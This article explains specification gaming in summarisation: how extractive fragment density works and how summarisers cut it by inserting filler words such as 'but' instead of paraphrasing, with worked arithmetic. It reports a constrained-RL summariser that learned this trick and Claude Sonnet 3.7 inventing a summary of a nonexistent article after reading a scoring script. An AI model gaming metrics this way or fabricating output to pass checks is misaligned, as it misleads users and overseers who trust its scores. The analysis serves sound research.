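# Specification gaming in constrained text generation: how summarisers exploit surface measures such as extractive fragment density

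## How summarisers are trained and how copying is measured

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to produce a short text that keeps the important points of a longer one. An extractive summariser copies parts of the source and joins them. An abstractive summariser writes new phrases and may use words that do not appear in the source. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) draws the distinction in roughly these terms, and it is still the usual one.

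Developers often want a summariser to copy less, so they measure how much its summaries copy and train it to lower that number. But a text generator can often meet a numerical target through a simple change of wording that doesn't help the reader. One team trained a summariser to copy less, and it learned to insert the word "but" into passages it went on copying. Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming.

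Few neural summarisers are purely extractive or purely abstractive. The pointer-generator network, a common design of the late 2010s, combines both approaches. Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Multi-News* that at every step the network computes one set of probabilities over a fixed vocabulary and another over the words of the source, then weights the two using a number between 0 and 1. If the weighting favours the source for thirty steps in a row, the output may well be a copied sentence. Training, rather than the design itself, determines how often this happens.

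### Imitating a reference, or chasing a score

Developers compare a model's output with a reference summary, which is written by a person. Large datasets collect reference summaries rather haphazardly. In the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which many summarisation experiments use, they are bullet points from the two news sites, joined end to end. *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) takes them from the description fields in the code of web pages, which editors and journalists fill in for search engines and social media. It contains 1,321,995 articles with summaries, from 38 publishers, dating from 1998 to 2017. The articles average 659 words and the summaries 27.

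The most common way to use such pairs is imitation. The model sees the article and the opening words of the reference, and has to predict the next word of the reference. Training then minimises this loss:

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the article and $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th word of the reference. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each word the human wrote. Paulus and colleagues point to two weaknesses. First, the model continues a human's text during training but its own text in use, so errors accumulate. Second, an article has many good summaries, but the loss rewards only the one in the dataset.

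Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The model produces something, a program gives it a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the version that Paulus and colleagues used, the model writes two summaries of each article. For one of them, $y^s$, it draws each word at random according to its own probabilities. For the other, $\hat{y}$, it takes the likeliest word at every step. With $r$ as the reward, the loss is

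$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

When the random summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, so reducing the loss raises the probability of the words in that summary. When it scores lower, reducing the loss lowers that probability. This method is needed because scores of this sort come from counting words, so they don't change smoothly with the model's parameters and provide no gradient for ordinary training.

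The reward reflects only a summary's score, so training reinforces a summary that scored well by restating the article neatly just as strongly as one that got the same score through an accident of wording.

ROUGE, one of two commonly used scores, counts the words and short word sequences that a generated summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even with gaps. Only exact matches count, so relying on ROUGE alone puts systems that paraphrase at a disadvantage, as Grusky and colleagues warn.

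BERTScore compares the summary with the reference using contextual embeddings from BERT, a language model. A contextual embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word as it occurs in its sentence, so different words with similar meanings can still match. Chan, Wang and King (2021) chose BERTScore as their reward in *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process* because ROUGE cannot match paraphrases.

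Training a summariser on a metric raises its score on that metric. On CNN/Daily Mail, reinforcement learning on ROUGE raised the ROUGE-1 score of Paulus and colleagues' model from 38.30 to 41.16. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) describes a dialogue summariser trained by imitation and then by reinforcement. With BERTScore as the only reward, a small model scored 47.21 on ROUGE-1. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised its ROUGE-1 score to 58.00 but barely changed its BERTScore (83.10 to 83.22). We can't tell from these scores alone whether a reader would have noticed any improvement. Paulus and colleagues warned in 2017 that a system can game such metrics without producing more readable or relevant summaries.

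### Proxies, and what counts as gaming them

ROUGE is a proxy measure, meaning that it is easy to compute and stands in for the quality somebody actually wants. Training can involve more than one proxy. *LexLattice* (2026) presents an extractive summariser that first learns to agree with an ideal selection of passages. The paper describes this agreement as a proxy for the quality of the finished extract, and so adds a round of reinforcement learning on that quality "directly". The reward in this round is the average of three ROUGE scores, which is also a proxy, though a closer one.

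*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning, gives two reasons why proxy measures are hard to avoid: the real goal may be achieved too rarely to learn from, or it may be too hard to define precisely. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, winning is so rare that developers commonly train programs on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

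Specification gaming means satisfying a stated target in a way that defeats its purpose. Many writers call the same thing reward hacking. The usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues add that the flipped block is a success for someone who is only testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a way to get the reward. It is a problem only for someone who wants stacked blocks, and the fault then lies in the specification.

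*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets two conditions for specification gaming: the developers or users did not intend the action, and it scores highly. In one of the paper's tests, a language model has to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. In the default setting, the missing task is to summarise an article. According to the prompt, a script will loosely check whether every task has an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring script and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The answer fitted the format, so it met both conditions. A garbled answer that the script rejected would have been an ordinary failure. Similarly, a summariser fails if it keeps copying when its user asked for little copying,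 but it is gaming the measure if it reaches the requested figure by inserting a pointless word.

Tampering with the scoring code differs from gaming the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where a system exploits a badly specified reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the plainest form of tampering, which is altering the reward function's source code or output. A summariser that inserts "but" is not tampering, because the scoring program is unchanged and still computes the right value for the text. Usage varies, and Krakovna and colleagues list tampering among the challenges within specification gaming. The remedies differ, however, since tampering requires more secure software, while gaming requires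 a better measure. A summariser like the one Chan and colleagues trained can only output words, so it cannot tamper with the scoring code.

### Finding the copied fragments

To measure copying one has to decide which parts of a summary count as copied. Grusky and colleagues do this with extractive fragments, runs of words in the summary that also appear, in the same order and unbroken, in the source. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right:

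1. Take the current summary word and find every place where it occurs in the article.
2. From each of those places, compare the article and the summary word by word until they differ.
3. Keep the longest run found. Record it as a fragment and jump to the summary word just after it.
4. If the word occurs nowhere in the article, mark it as new and move on by one word.
5. Repeat until the summary ends.

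The procedure is "greedy", meaning that it takes the longest run available at each position and never goes back to try another division.

Suppose an article contains the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge after engineers found cracks in two of its supports", and the summary reads "The council voted to close the old bridge because engineers found cracks." The summary's first word, "the", occurs twice in the article. The match starting at "the old bridge" ends after one word, but the match starting at "The council voted" runs for three, so the procedure records the three-word fragment. It restarts at "to" and finds the five-word fragment "to close the old bridge". "Because" is not in the article, and "engineers found cracks" gives another three-word fragment. The twelve-word summary therefore contains fragments of 3, 5 and 3 words. The position of each fragment in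 the article doesn't matter.

The pseudocode in the original paper has an off-by-one error in its length test. As printed, it skips single-word matches, which the paper's prose description includes. Over thousands of summaries this would change the figures, so implementations should follow the prose.

### Coverage and density

Grusky and colleagues compute two quantities from the fragments. Write $n$ for the number of words in the summary and $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_k$ for the lengths of its $k$ fragments. Coverage is the share of summary words that lie inside fragments:

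$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_k}{n}$$

Extractive fragment density, or density for short, has the same form with the lengths squared:

$$\text{Density} = \frac{\ell_1^2 + \ell_2^2 + \cdots + \ell_k^2}{n}$$

Their example is a ten-word summary containing two fragments, of three and four words. Its coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7, and its density is (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5.

The formula squares fragment lengths because it averages over words. Each word in the summary gets a value equal to the length of the fragment it sits in, or zero if the word is new. A fragment of length $\ell$ has $\ell$ words, each with the value $\ell$, so it adds $\ell^2$ to the total. In the example, the shorter fragment has 3 words and adds 9, the longer one has 4 words and adds 16, and the three new words add nothing. The average over all ten words is therefore 2.5.

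What this buys is sensitivity to long runs. Coverage cannot tell a summary that lifts a whole clause from one that happens to use the same vocabulary in a new order, and a writer can use an article's own words to express something the article never said. If the seven copied words in the example formed a single run, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would be 4.9. If they were seven isolated words, density would drop to 0.7. (The same sensitivity means that one inserted word, by splitting a long run, can pull density down sharply.)

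Papers do not always describe density correctly in words. *SummEval* (2020), a review of summarisation metrics, correctly defines it as the average length of the fragment to which each summary word belongs. The divisor is therefore the number of words in the summary, not the number of fragments. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) describes density as the average length of the shared spans, which would be 3.5 in the ten-word example. Chan and colleagues describe it as the "mean square of the extractive fragment lengths", which would be 12.5, though their accompanying formula is correct.

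Density also has no fixed upper limit. A ten-word summary copied in one piece has a density of 10, and a sixty-word summary copied in one piece has a density of 60. In *PeerSum*, Li, Qi and Lau (2022) studied a dataset of academic peer reviews whose summaries had fewer copied words than those in several comparable datasets but longer copied runs. They guessed that the summary writers had occasionally reused long technical phrases. They concluded that density does not reflect how abstractive a summary is overall, because it uses raw lengths.

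### From describing summaries to steering them

Grusky and colleagues created the measure to describe their Newsroom dataset, and they plotted coverage against density for each publisher to show how much the summaries varied. BuzzFeed's summaries had low density, with few long copied runs. The CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries scored higher on both measures than any Newsroom publisher or any other dataset in the comparison. None of these summaries had been optimised for the measure, because editors wrote them years before it existed.

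Researchers now also use coverage and density to judge models. Wang and colleagues trained small summarisers on the output of large language models and compared them on CNN/Daily Mail articles. Human-written summaries had a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07, and the large models were close, at 0.83 and 2.70. The small summarisers had coverages of 0.93 to 0.98 and densities from about 6 to over 18, depending on the training data and on how the researchers ranked the examples. Those densities are three to nine times the human figure, so researchers who want to reduce copying are responding to a real tendency in small summarisers.

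Inferring new wording from a low density is riskier. *SinBrief* (2026), on a summariser for Sinhala legal documents, reports a density of about 3, against about 8 for extractive systems, and concludes that the system generates more novel text than any rival. Yet the system's coverage was about 0.96, so only about 4 per cent of its words were new. Two abstractive rivals had densities of about 4 but coverages between 0.855 and 0.913, so their summaries had at least twice the proportion of new words. The system's low density shows only that the runs it copied were shorter.

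There are decent reasons to go further and set a target for copying. A publisher may want less verbatim text. Chan and colleagues suggest that teachers could use a highly abstractive summary to demonstrate paraphrase, and they train their summariser to keep its density within a range that the user picks. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) penalises copying while the model is writing. Each copied fragment lowers the score of a candidate summary, and a long fragment lowers it more than several short ones of the same total length, much as density gives long fragments more weight by squaring their lengths. With current language models, the target can be stated in the prompt. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) includes prompts for a summary with a set share of its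 words verbatim from the article, and for a rewrite if the model misses that target.

Chan and colleagues note that abstraction proper means generalising the concepts in the source, and that novelty of text is only a proxy for it. Density is one way to measure that novelty. A teacher who wants an example of good paraphrase and asks for low density has therefore substituted novel text for good paraphrase, and then low density for novel text.

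## How a few changed words lower density without paraphrase

Density scores each copied word by the length of the copied run it belongs to, so breaking a long run lowers the score of every word in it. Rewriting a sentence breaks runs, but changing or adding a single word can also break one. The densities given here for invented sentences were calculated by hand with the formula of Grusky and colleagues, not measured from any summariser's output.

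Take a copied run of $n$ words and cut it into pieces of $a$ and $b$ words, so that $n = a + b$. Before the cut, the run adds $n^2$ to the sum of squares:

$$n^2 = (a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$$

Cutting a copied run of $n$ words into pieces of $a$ and $b$ words reduces its contribution from $n^2$ to $a^2 + b^2$, a loss of $2ab$. The loss is largest when the pieces are equal. A cut in the middle removes $n^2/2$, half of the run's contribution, while a cut after the first word removes only $2(n-1)$.

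### One sentence and some cheap edits

Suppose an article ends with this sentence of twenty words:

> The river burst its banks near Alford early on Sunday; forty homes in the lower town lay underwater by noon.

Ignore punctuation and capital letters for now. A summary that copies the sentence whole has one fragment of 20 words, a density of 400/20 = 20 and a coverage of 1.0. Now put "but" where the semicolon was:

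> The river burst its banks near Alford early on Sunday but forty homes in the lower town lay underwater by noon.

There are ten copied words on each side of "but", so the density is (100 + 100)/21 = 9.52. One new word has more than halved the score but lowered coverage only to 20/21, or 0.95. The effect depends on the new word's position, and density would be 11.90 if it came after the fifth word and 17.24 if it came after the first.

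This assumes that "but" appears nowhere in the article. If it does, the matching procedure counts it as a one-word fragment, so the density is 201/21 = 9.57 and coverage returns to 1.0. If the article contains the pair "but forty", the procedure matches those two words together and leaves a run of nine, so the density drops to 185/21 = 8.81.

Other small edits do much the same. The table lists them roughly from the least harmful to the most harmful to the meaning.

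| Edit to the copied sentence | Fragments | Density | Coverage | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20.00 | 1.00 | None |
| The semicolon becomes a dash (if punctuation marks count as words) | 10, 10 | 9.52 | 0.95 | None |
| "Forty" becomes "40" | 10, 9 | 9.05 | 0.95 | None |
| "Homes" becomes "houses" | 11, 8 | 9.25 | 0.95 | Almost none |
| "Early on Sunday" moves to the front | 3, 7, 10 | 7.90 | 1.00 | Slight change of emphasis |
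| The two halves change places | 10, 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | The flood comes before its cause |
| "But" goes in between the halves | 10, 10 | 9.52 | 0.95 | Adds a contrast that the article lacks |

Every edit cuts density by at least half, and none takes coverage below 0.95. Density does not predict the result in the last column. For example, writing "40" for "forty" lowers density more than inserting a false "but" does. Reordering lowers density the most and needs no new words.

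The punctuation row depends on the tokeniser, which splits the text into words. If it treats a semicolon as a word, the original sentence has 21 words and a density of 21, and changing one mark lowers the density to 9.52. Scores for computer code have a similar weakness. *CreativeBench* (2026) includes a novelty score that partly compares programs by their overlapping four-character strings. Extreme changes to indentation and tabs can noticeably shift that part of the score without changing what the program does. The remedy is to standardise the spacing before scoring, after which most edits that preserve the program's behaviour have little effect.

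In real summarisers, too, density can change a lot while coverage changes little. Wang and colleagues trained a small summariser on examples that a language model had ranked. When they replaced training summaries from a single large model with summaries from nine, the density of the small summariser's output fell from 14.80 to 5.97, while coverage fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. They interpret the general drop across their models as a move towards human style, but shorter copied runs alone could produce much the same averages, as with SinBrief.

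### Getting under a cut-off

Each further cut lowers density by less than the one before. Adding one to five evenly spaced new words lowers the flood sentence's density from 20 to 9.52, 6.09, 4.35, 3.33 and 2.72 respectively. A single cut also has less effect in a longer summary, because the divisor is the length of the whole summary. A 60-word summary made of three copied twenty-word sentences from different parts of an article has a density of 20, and adding one "but" in the middle of one sentence lowers it only to 16.39.

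So one inserted word cannot make a wholly copied summary look abstractive. It can make a big difference to a summary that is already near a boundary, and targets often come as boundaries. Chan and colleagues sort summaries into three levels, with low abstractiveness above a density of 3.3, high abstractiveness at 1.3 or below, and medium in between. Here is an invented source sentence:

> Residents say the clinic has kind, experienced nurses and doctors, yet managers are shutting it in June because the roof leaks.

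And a summary of twenty words:

> Locals report the clinic has kind, experienced nurses and doctors, though bosses will close it in summer over roof leaks.

The copied fragments are "the clinic has kind experienced nurses and doctors" (eight words), "it in" (two) and "roof leaks" (two). The other eight words are new. The density is (64 + 4 + 4)/20 = 3.6, which is just too high for the medium level. Now insert one word:

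> Locals report the clinic has kind but experienced nurses and doctors, though bosses will close it in summer over roof leaks.

The run of eight has become two runs of four, so the density is (16 + 16 + 4 + 4)/21 = 1.90, well within the medium level. The only other change is that the summary now suggests that kind staff are not usually experienced.

Two more insertions, "still" before "has" and "there" after "nurses", would leave the original run of eight words as four runs of two. With the other two fragments, the summary would have six two-word runs and a density of 24/23 = 1.04. In total, three filler words would move it from the lowest level of abstractiveness to the highest.

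### Why "but" is such a convenient word

Any word that the article lacks would break a run equally well, so the formula alone doesn't explain why a summariser would settle on "but". The likely reason is that a discourse marker, a word that signals how two pieces of text relate, fits almost anywhere. "But" can join two clauses, two adjectives or two verbs. It is a single word, and it needs no knowledge of the subject. To replace "underwater" a model has to find another word that suits a flooded house, whereas "but" works in an article about floods, football or interest rates. Training that rewards lower density can therefore reinforce the same habit on every article. (This is an inference. Chan and colleagues report the habit and did not test what caused it.)

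The summariser's design may also play a part. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied how a pointer-generator network trained on CNN/Daily Mail weights new words against copied ones. The network gave the most weight to its own vocabulary at full stops, commas and colons, and at words such as "where" and "when". In a preliminary look, they noticed the same tendency at conjunctions. All of these can join one clause to the next. One of the two models that Chan and colleagues trained was a pointer-generator network, so it may already have tended to supply its own word where two copied pieces join.

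The word "but" changes the meaning of the flood sentence, because it presents a consequence of the first half as a surprise. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, a 2021 benchmark for checking summaries against their sources, counts wrong links between statements, including wrong connectives, as a category of factual error. Automatic checks can easily miss such errors. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), three factuality metrics that work sentence by sentence or question by question did not correlate well with errors of this kind, because they do not assess the summary as a whole. One of the three, SummaC, did correlate strongly with errors about people, places and things, so a check could catch a wrong name and still miss a wrong "but".

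Some evidence about connectives comes from work that tries to raise density. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to make a language model copy more from the documents it consults, and they measure copying by coverage and density. One of their prompts has the model select sentences and put them in order. Another also lets it write short transitions between the copied pieces, which they call "discourse glue". Language models then judged the answers for two kinds of hallucination, in a tournament where a higher rating is better. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rating was 1,542 without the glue and 1,387 with it. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B also rated higher without the glue, by 183 and 108 points, while Mistral-7B rated slightly higher with it.

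In the three models where connectives were associated with lower ratings, the text with connectives also scored as more fluent on the usual automatic measure. The two prompts may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connectives. Still, the result fits the worry that a linking word such as "but" can make copied text read more smoothly while misstating how the pieces relate.

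### A real paraphrase for comparison

Here is a summary of the flood sentence by someone who has understood it:

> Floodwater covered forty houses in the lower town on Sunday morning after the river overflowed.

This summary starts with the damage, merges two mentions of time into one, and uses "after" to make the order of events explicit. It keeps some of the article's words, such as "the lower town", because there is no good reason to avoid them. Its fragments are "forty", "in the lower town", "on Sunday" and "the river", so its density is (1 + 16 + 4 + 4)/15 = 1.67 and its coverage is 0.60.

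Now compare a version that goes through the original and swaps six words:

> The river broke its banks outside Alford early this Sunday; forty houses in the lower district lay submerged by noon.

The word-for-word substitution keeps the article's exact structure, but its fragments have lengths of 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2, so its density is 30/20 = 1.50. By this measure it is more abstractive than the paraphrase.

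Wilber and colleagues count swapping synonyms as only one form of paraphrase and expect a truly abstractive model to manage more complex ones. *FEQA* (2020) describes abstraction as a range, from minor editing of one source sentence to condensing several sentences in new words. The useful distinction is how much of the source the writer had to understand. A surface edit changes the wording but keeps the source's selection and arrangement of content. A fuller paraphrase starts from what the sentence means and builds a new one, which may reuse some of the old words.

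Density cannot distinguish a few changed words from paraphrase, and other measures of copying have the same problem. *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), for example, uses a single figure, the copy rate, and takes a low value as a sign of more shortening, reordering, paraphrasing and abstraction.

Coverage helps somewhat to distinguish an altered copy from a paraphrase. It is 0.70 for the six-swap version and 0.95 for the copy with "but", against 0.60 for the paraphrase. But *DESCGEN* (2021), which presents a dataset of short descriptions of people and things, cites high coverage with low density as a sign that its data is "much more abstractive" than several news and encyclopaedia datasets, although a chopped-up copy would show the same pattern.

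Neither density nor coverage measures whether a summary is true. Changing "covered" to "spared" in the paraphrase would make the summary mean that forty houses escaped the flood, but the density would still be 1.67 and the coverage 0.60.

A model that has to avoid the source's words may well introduce factual errors. Wilber and colleagues forced their network, in steps, to rely more on its own vocabulary, and read the summaries it wrote for a few randomly chosen articles. One article was about a footballer who had scored six goals that season. With no forcing, the summary copied the figure correctly. Three-quarters of the way to full forcing, it gave six goals in one sentence and three in the next. At full forcing, it opened with a match that the article never mentioned. They saw little paraphrasing beyond simple substitutions at any setting. This was a small sample from an old and fairly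 weak model, and current language models paraphrase much better. But it shows why lower copying is poor evidence of skill at paraphrasing, since copying also falls when the model adds invented details.

### Published criticism of overlap measures

Researchers have long known that errors can make a summary look more abstractive. *Get To The Point* (2017), which introduced the pointer-generator network that Wilber and colleagues studied, compares systems by the share of word sequences in a summary that do not occur in the article. An older baseline system produced more of these novel sequences than the new one, but the paper notes that they included miscopied words and fabrications as well as good abstraction.

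In a larger test on creative writing, *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in stories by people and by language models. The team also scored how rare each expression's word sequences were in the models' training text. Writers were more likely to find rarer expressions creative, but they judged only about 9 per cent of the expressions in the rarest quarter to be creative. For the two open models in the main study, rarer expressions were also less likely to fit their context, an effect that did not appear in the human stories. This score measures a different kind of novelty from fragment density, since it compares wording with trillions of words rather than one article, but both scores reward unfamiliar strings of words whether or not they make sense.

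*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* makes the criticism closest to the "but" problem. It notes that measures based on unbroken runs miss long copies "broken up by minor changes". In its example, a summary copies a fifteen-word passage about a supreme court but changes "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that". This leaves runs of 5, 5 and 3 words, so by hand calculation the density falls from 15 to (5² + 5² + 3²)/15 = 3.93.

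To catch such cases, the paper also measures the longest common subsequence between the summary and its source. ROUGE-L uses the same match, which allows gaps between matching words. Thirteen of the fifteen words appear in both texts in the same order (the paper reports twelve), so this measure still shows heavy copying.

The same paper shows how far the two measures can diverge. On CNN/Daily Mail, a moderate penalty on copying cut the average density of a summariser's output from 15.4 to 4.6, while the share of summary words in the common subsequence fell only from 89.4 to 77.8 per cent. Common words inflate that share, which was above 50 per cent even for a much more abstractive summariser, but much of the source's wording evidently stayed in its original order. Readers preferred the penalised summaries for informativeness, by 46.5 per cent to 36.5, and slightly preferred them for coherence.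 The share of sampled sentences that human judges found factual dropped from 91.2 to 87.0 per cent. Lower density brought some real benefit here, with some loss of accuracy, so it would be wrong to treat every broken run as gaming.

A common subsequence measure can also miss copying when the text is reordered. If the two halves of the flood sentence change places, only ten of the twenty words can match in order, and the measure falls from 1.0 to 0.5. That is one reason to combine it with other measures, as the paper does.

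Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) object in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that the usual share of novel word sequences ignores the lengths of the article and the summary. Their score cubes the share of the summary that does not overlap with the source, then multiplies the result by a factor based on the two lengths. When the overlap counts single words, the length of a copied run does not affect it, so splitting a run gains almost nothing. The cubed part is (1/21)³, or about 0.0001, for the flood sentence with "but", 0.027 for the six-swap version and 0.064 for the real paraphrase. This order is more sensible than the one density gives.

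The false version with "spared" also scores 0.064. Katwe and colleagues flag a summary as a possible hallucination for a person to check if it is far more novel than its reference summary. On 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles, this put 22 summaries by Pegasus, an abstractive model, in the highest risk group. The check would normally miss a copied sentence with one false "but", because almost none of its wording is new.

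## The summariser that learned to insert "but"

The best-documented case of a summariser lowering its density without paraphrasing comes from a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues. They wanted users to choose one property of a summary: its length, the people and organisations it covers, or how abstractive it is. They trained a pointer-generator network and DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the language model GPT-2. Both are very small by today's standards, so the study is better evidence of how this kind of training can go wrong than of what a current model would do.

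### Asking for a level of abstractiveness

The user picks low abstractiveness (a density above 3.3), medium, or high (a density of 1.3 or less). Each level has its own control token, an extra item in the model's vocabulary. For the pointer-generator network, the token goes just before the article. For DistilGPT2, it goes into the "TL;DR" prompt that triggers the summary.

The model is first trained to imitate reference summaries. Each article comes with a token for the level of its reference summary, so the model can learn to connect the token with a style of writing. When the model is in use, the user chooses the level.

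On its own, this hardly worked. When the token was set to low abstractiveness, both models complied more than 99 per cent of the time, because they copied a lot anyway. When it was set to high abstractiveness on CNN/Daily Mail articles, DistilGPT2 complied 0.01 per cent of the time, or about one article in the test set of 11,490. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the imitation loss, which does not penalise a summary for missing the requested level.

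### A reward with limits attached

They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, with BERTScore against the reference summary as the reward. They set it up as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting step by step: an agent sees a state, takes an action and may receive a reward. Here the state is the article plus the words written so far, the action is the choice of the next word, and the reward arrives only when the summary ends. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a threshold that its average must not exceed. In symbols, training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

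$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i(y)] \le \alpha_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, m$$

Here $y$ is a summary the model writes, $r(y)$ is its reward, $c_i(y)$ is its $i$-th cost and $\alpha_i$ is the threshold for that cost. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the model might write. Much work on safe robots uses the same form, except that the costs build up over many steps, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.

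The cost for abstractiveness is the number of levels between the summary's actual level and the requested one, divided by three, so it can only be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Chan and colleagues divide by the number of levels to keep large costs from overwhelming the reward. They set the threshold to zero, and since the cost can't be negative, the average cost can meet that threshold only if every summary is at the requested level.

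This cost depends only on which side of a boundary the density falls on. If the user asks for medium abstractiveness, a summary with a density of 3.4 has the same cost as one with a density of 60. The model gets no credit for lowering the density from 60 to 3.4 but full credit for lowering it from 3.4 to 3.3, which can take as little as one inserted word.

### How training sets the size of the penalty

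Ordinary gradient training has no direct way to impose a limit, so Chan and colleagues turn each limit into a penalty. They follow Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, who developed the method on simulated robots. Write $J(\theta)$ for the average reward and $J_{c_i}(\theta)$ for the average of the $i$-th cost. The penalised objective, called the Lagrangian, is

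$$L(\lambda, \theta) = J(\theta) - \sum_{i} \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\theta) - \alpha_i\big)$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number that sets how heavily a violation counts. Training maximises $L$ over the model's parameters while minimising it over the multipliers. If a cost is above its threshold, the bracket is positive, and $L$ falls without limit as the multiplier grows. If the cost is below its threshold, the bracket is negative, so the best multiplier is zero and the penalty disappears. A model that exceeds any threshold therefore ends up with a worse objective than one that meets them all.

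Two updates alternate. Both use a summary drawn at random from the model, because nobody can average over every possible summary:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_1 \Big(r(y) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(y) - b\Big) \nabla_\theta \log p(y)$$

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \eta_2 \big(c_i(y) - \alpha_i\big)$$

The step sizes are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and $p(y)$ is the probability the model assigns to the summary. The first update uses the method of Paulus and colleagues but subtracts the penalties from the reward. Here $b$ is the BERTScore of the summary the model produces by choosing the most likely word at each step. The second update raises the multiplier when the cost is above its threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. Tessler and colleagues use smaller steps for the multipliers than for the model's parameters, so that the model can adapt to a penalty before it changes much.

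According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the approach is still often the most practical way to train a model under constraints.

### Why the multiplier can only rise

For the abstractiveness limit, the threshold is 0 and the cost is 0, 1/3 or 2/3. The second update therefore adds 0, $\eta_2/3$ or $2\eta_2/3$ to the multiplier. The multiplier stays the same when a summary is at the right level, rises when it isn't, and never falls.

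Chan and colleagues noticed the rise in a training run for length control, which uses a cost of the same form. Over about 35 checkpoints, 4,000 training steps apart, the average costs fell while the multipliers kept growing. The multipliers started at 0.01, and the scale on the plot of their growth runs to 1.5. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the multiplier as a feedback controller, like the one in a thermostat, whose output is a running total of past violations. When the threshold is zero, that total has no negative entries.

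Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, also set a threshold of zero when they trained heat pump controllers to save energy while keeping a house within set temperatures. Some training episodes began with the house already too hot or too cold, so no controller could reduce the violation to zero, and the multiplier climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. The resulting controllers used about 30 per cent more energy than controllers with a fixed penalty weight of 2, though they also kept the temperature closer to the target. Liebeskind and colleagues note that the size of this difference depends on the cap they happened to choose. A positive threshold would have let the multiplier settle, but it would also have changed the requirement by permitting some violation.

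A summariser faces the same difficulty if it cannot hit the requested level every time. The update that Chan and colleagues describe has no cap, so the final weight depends on the step size and the length of training. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) also explains that when a constraint stays unmet for a long time, the multiplier can grow until it makes learning unstable.

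### The alternative of choosing weights by hand

The older approach is to subtract each penalty from the reward with a fixed weight, which someone has to find by trial and error. Tessler and colleagues show the difficulty with simulated robots, which they wanted to move well while using less than 25 per cent torque on average, to spare the motors. A weight of 0.1 cut the torque of one robot, HalfCheetah, to 13.87 per cent, but its reward fell to roughly zero. The same weight left a humanoid robot above the limit, at 28.5 per cent. With an adaptive multiplier, HalfCheetah reached a reward of 1,547 at 26.7 per cent torque, slightly over the limit, and the humanoid used 24.3 per cent.

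Chan and colleagues also trained DistilGPT2 with hand-tuned weights. The abstractiveness task required three, and the best weight on the level cost was 0.3 for one dataset and 0.4 for the other. The hand-tuned and constrained models performed about equally well. For high abstractiveness on their Newsroom articles, the hand-tuned model complied 80.95 per cent of the time and the constrained model 87.09 per cent. On CNN/Daily Mail, both complied about 2 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues argue that a threshold is still easier to choose than a weight, because it has a plain meaning in the units of the cost. This seems right, although with a threshold of zero, the step size and the length of training determine the weight.

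Tessler and colleagues note that agents often learn to exploit loopholes in a reward, and they suggest constraints as a possible remedy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training converges to a model that satisfies the constraint. The proof covers only the constraint as written, and a copied sentence with enough filler words inserted satisfies a density limit as fully as a paraphrase does.

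### What the model did

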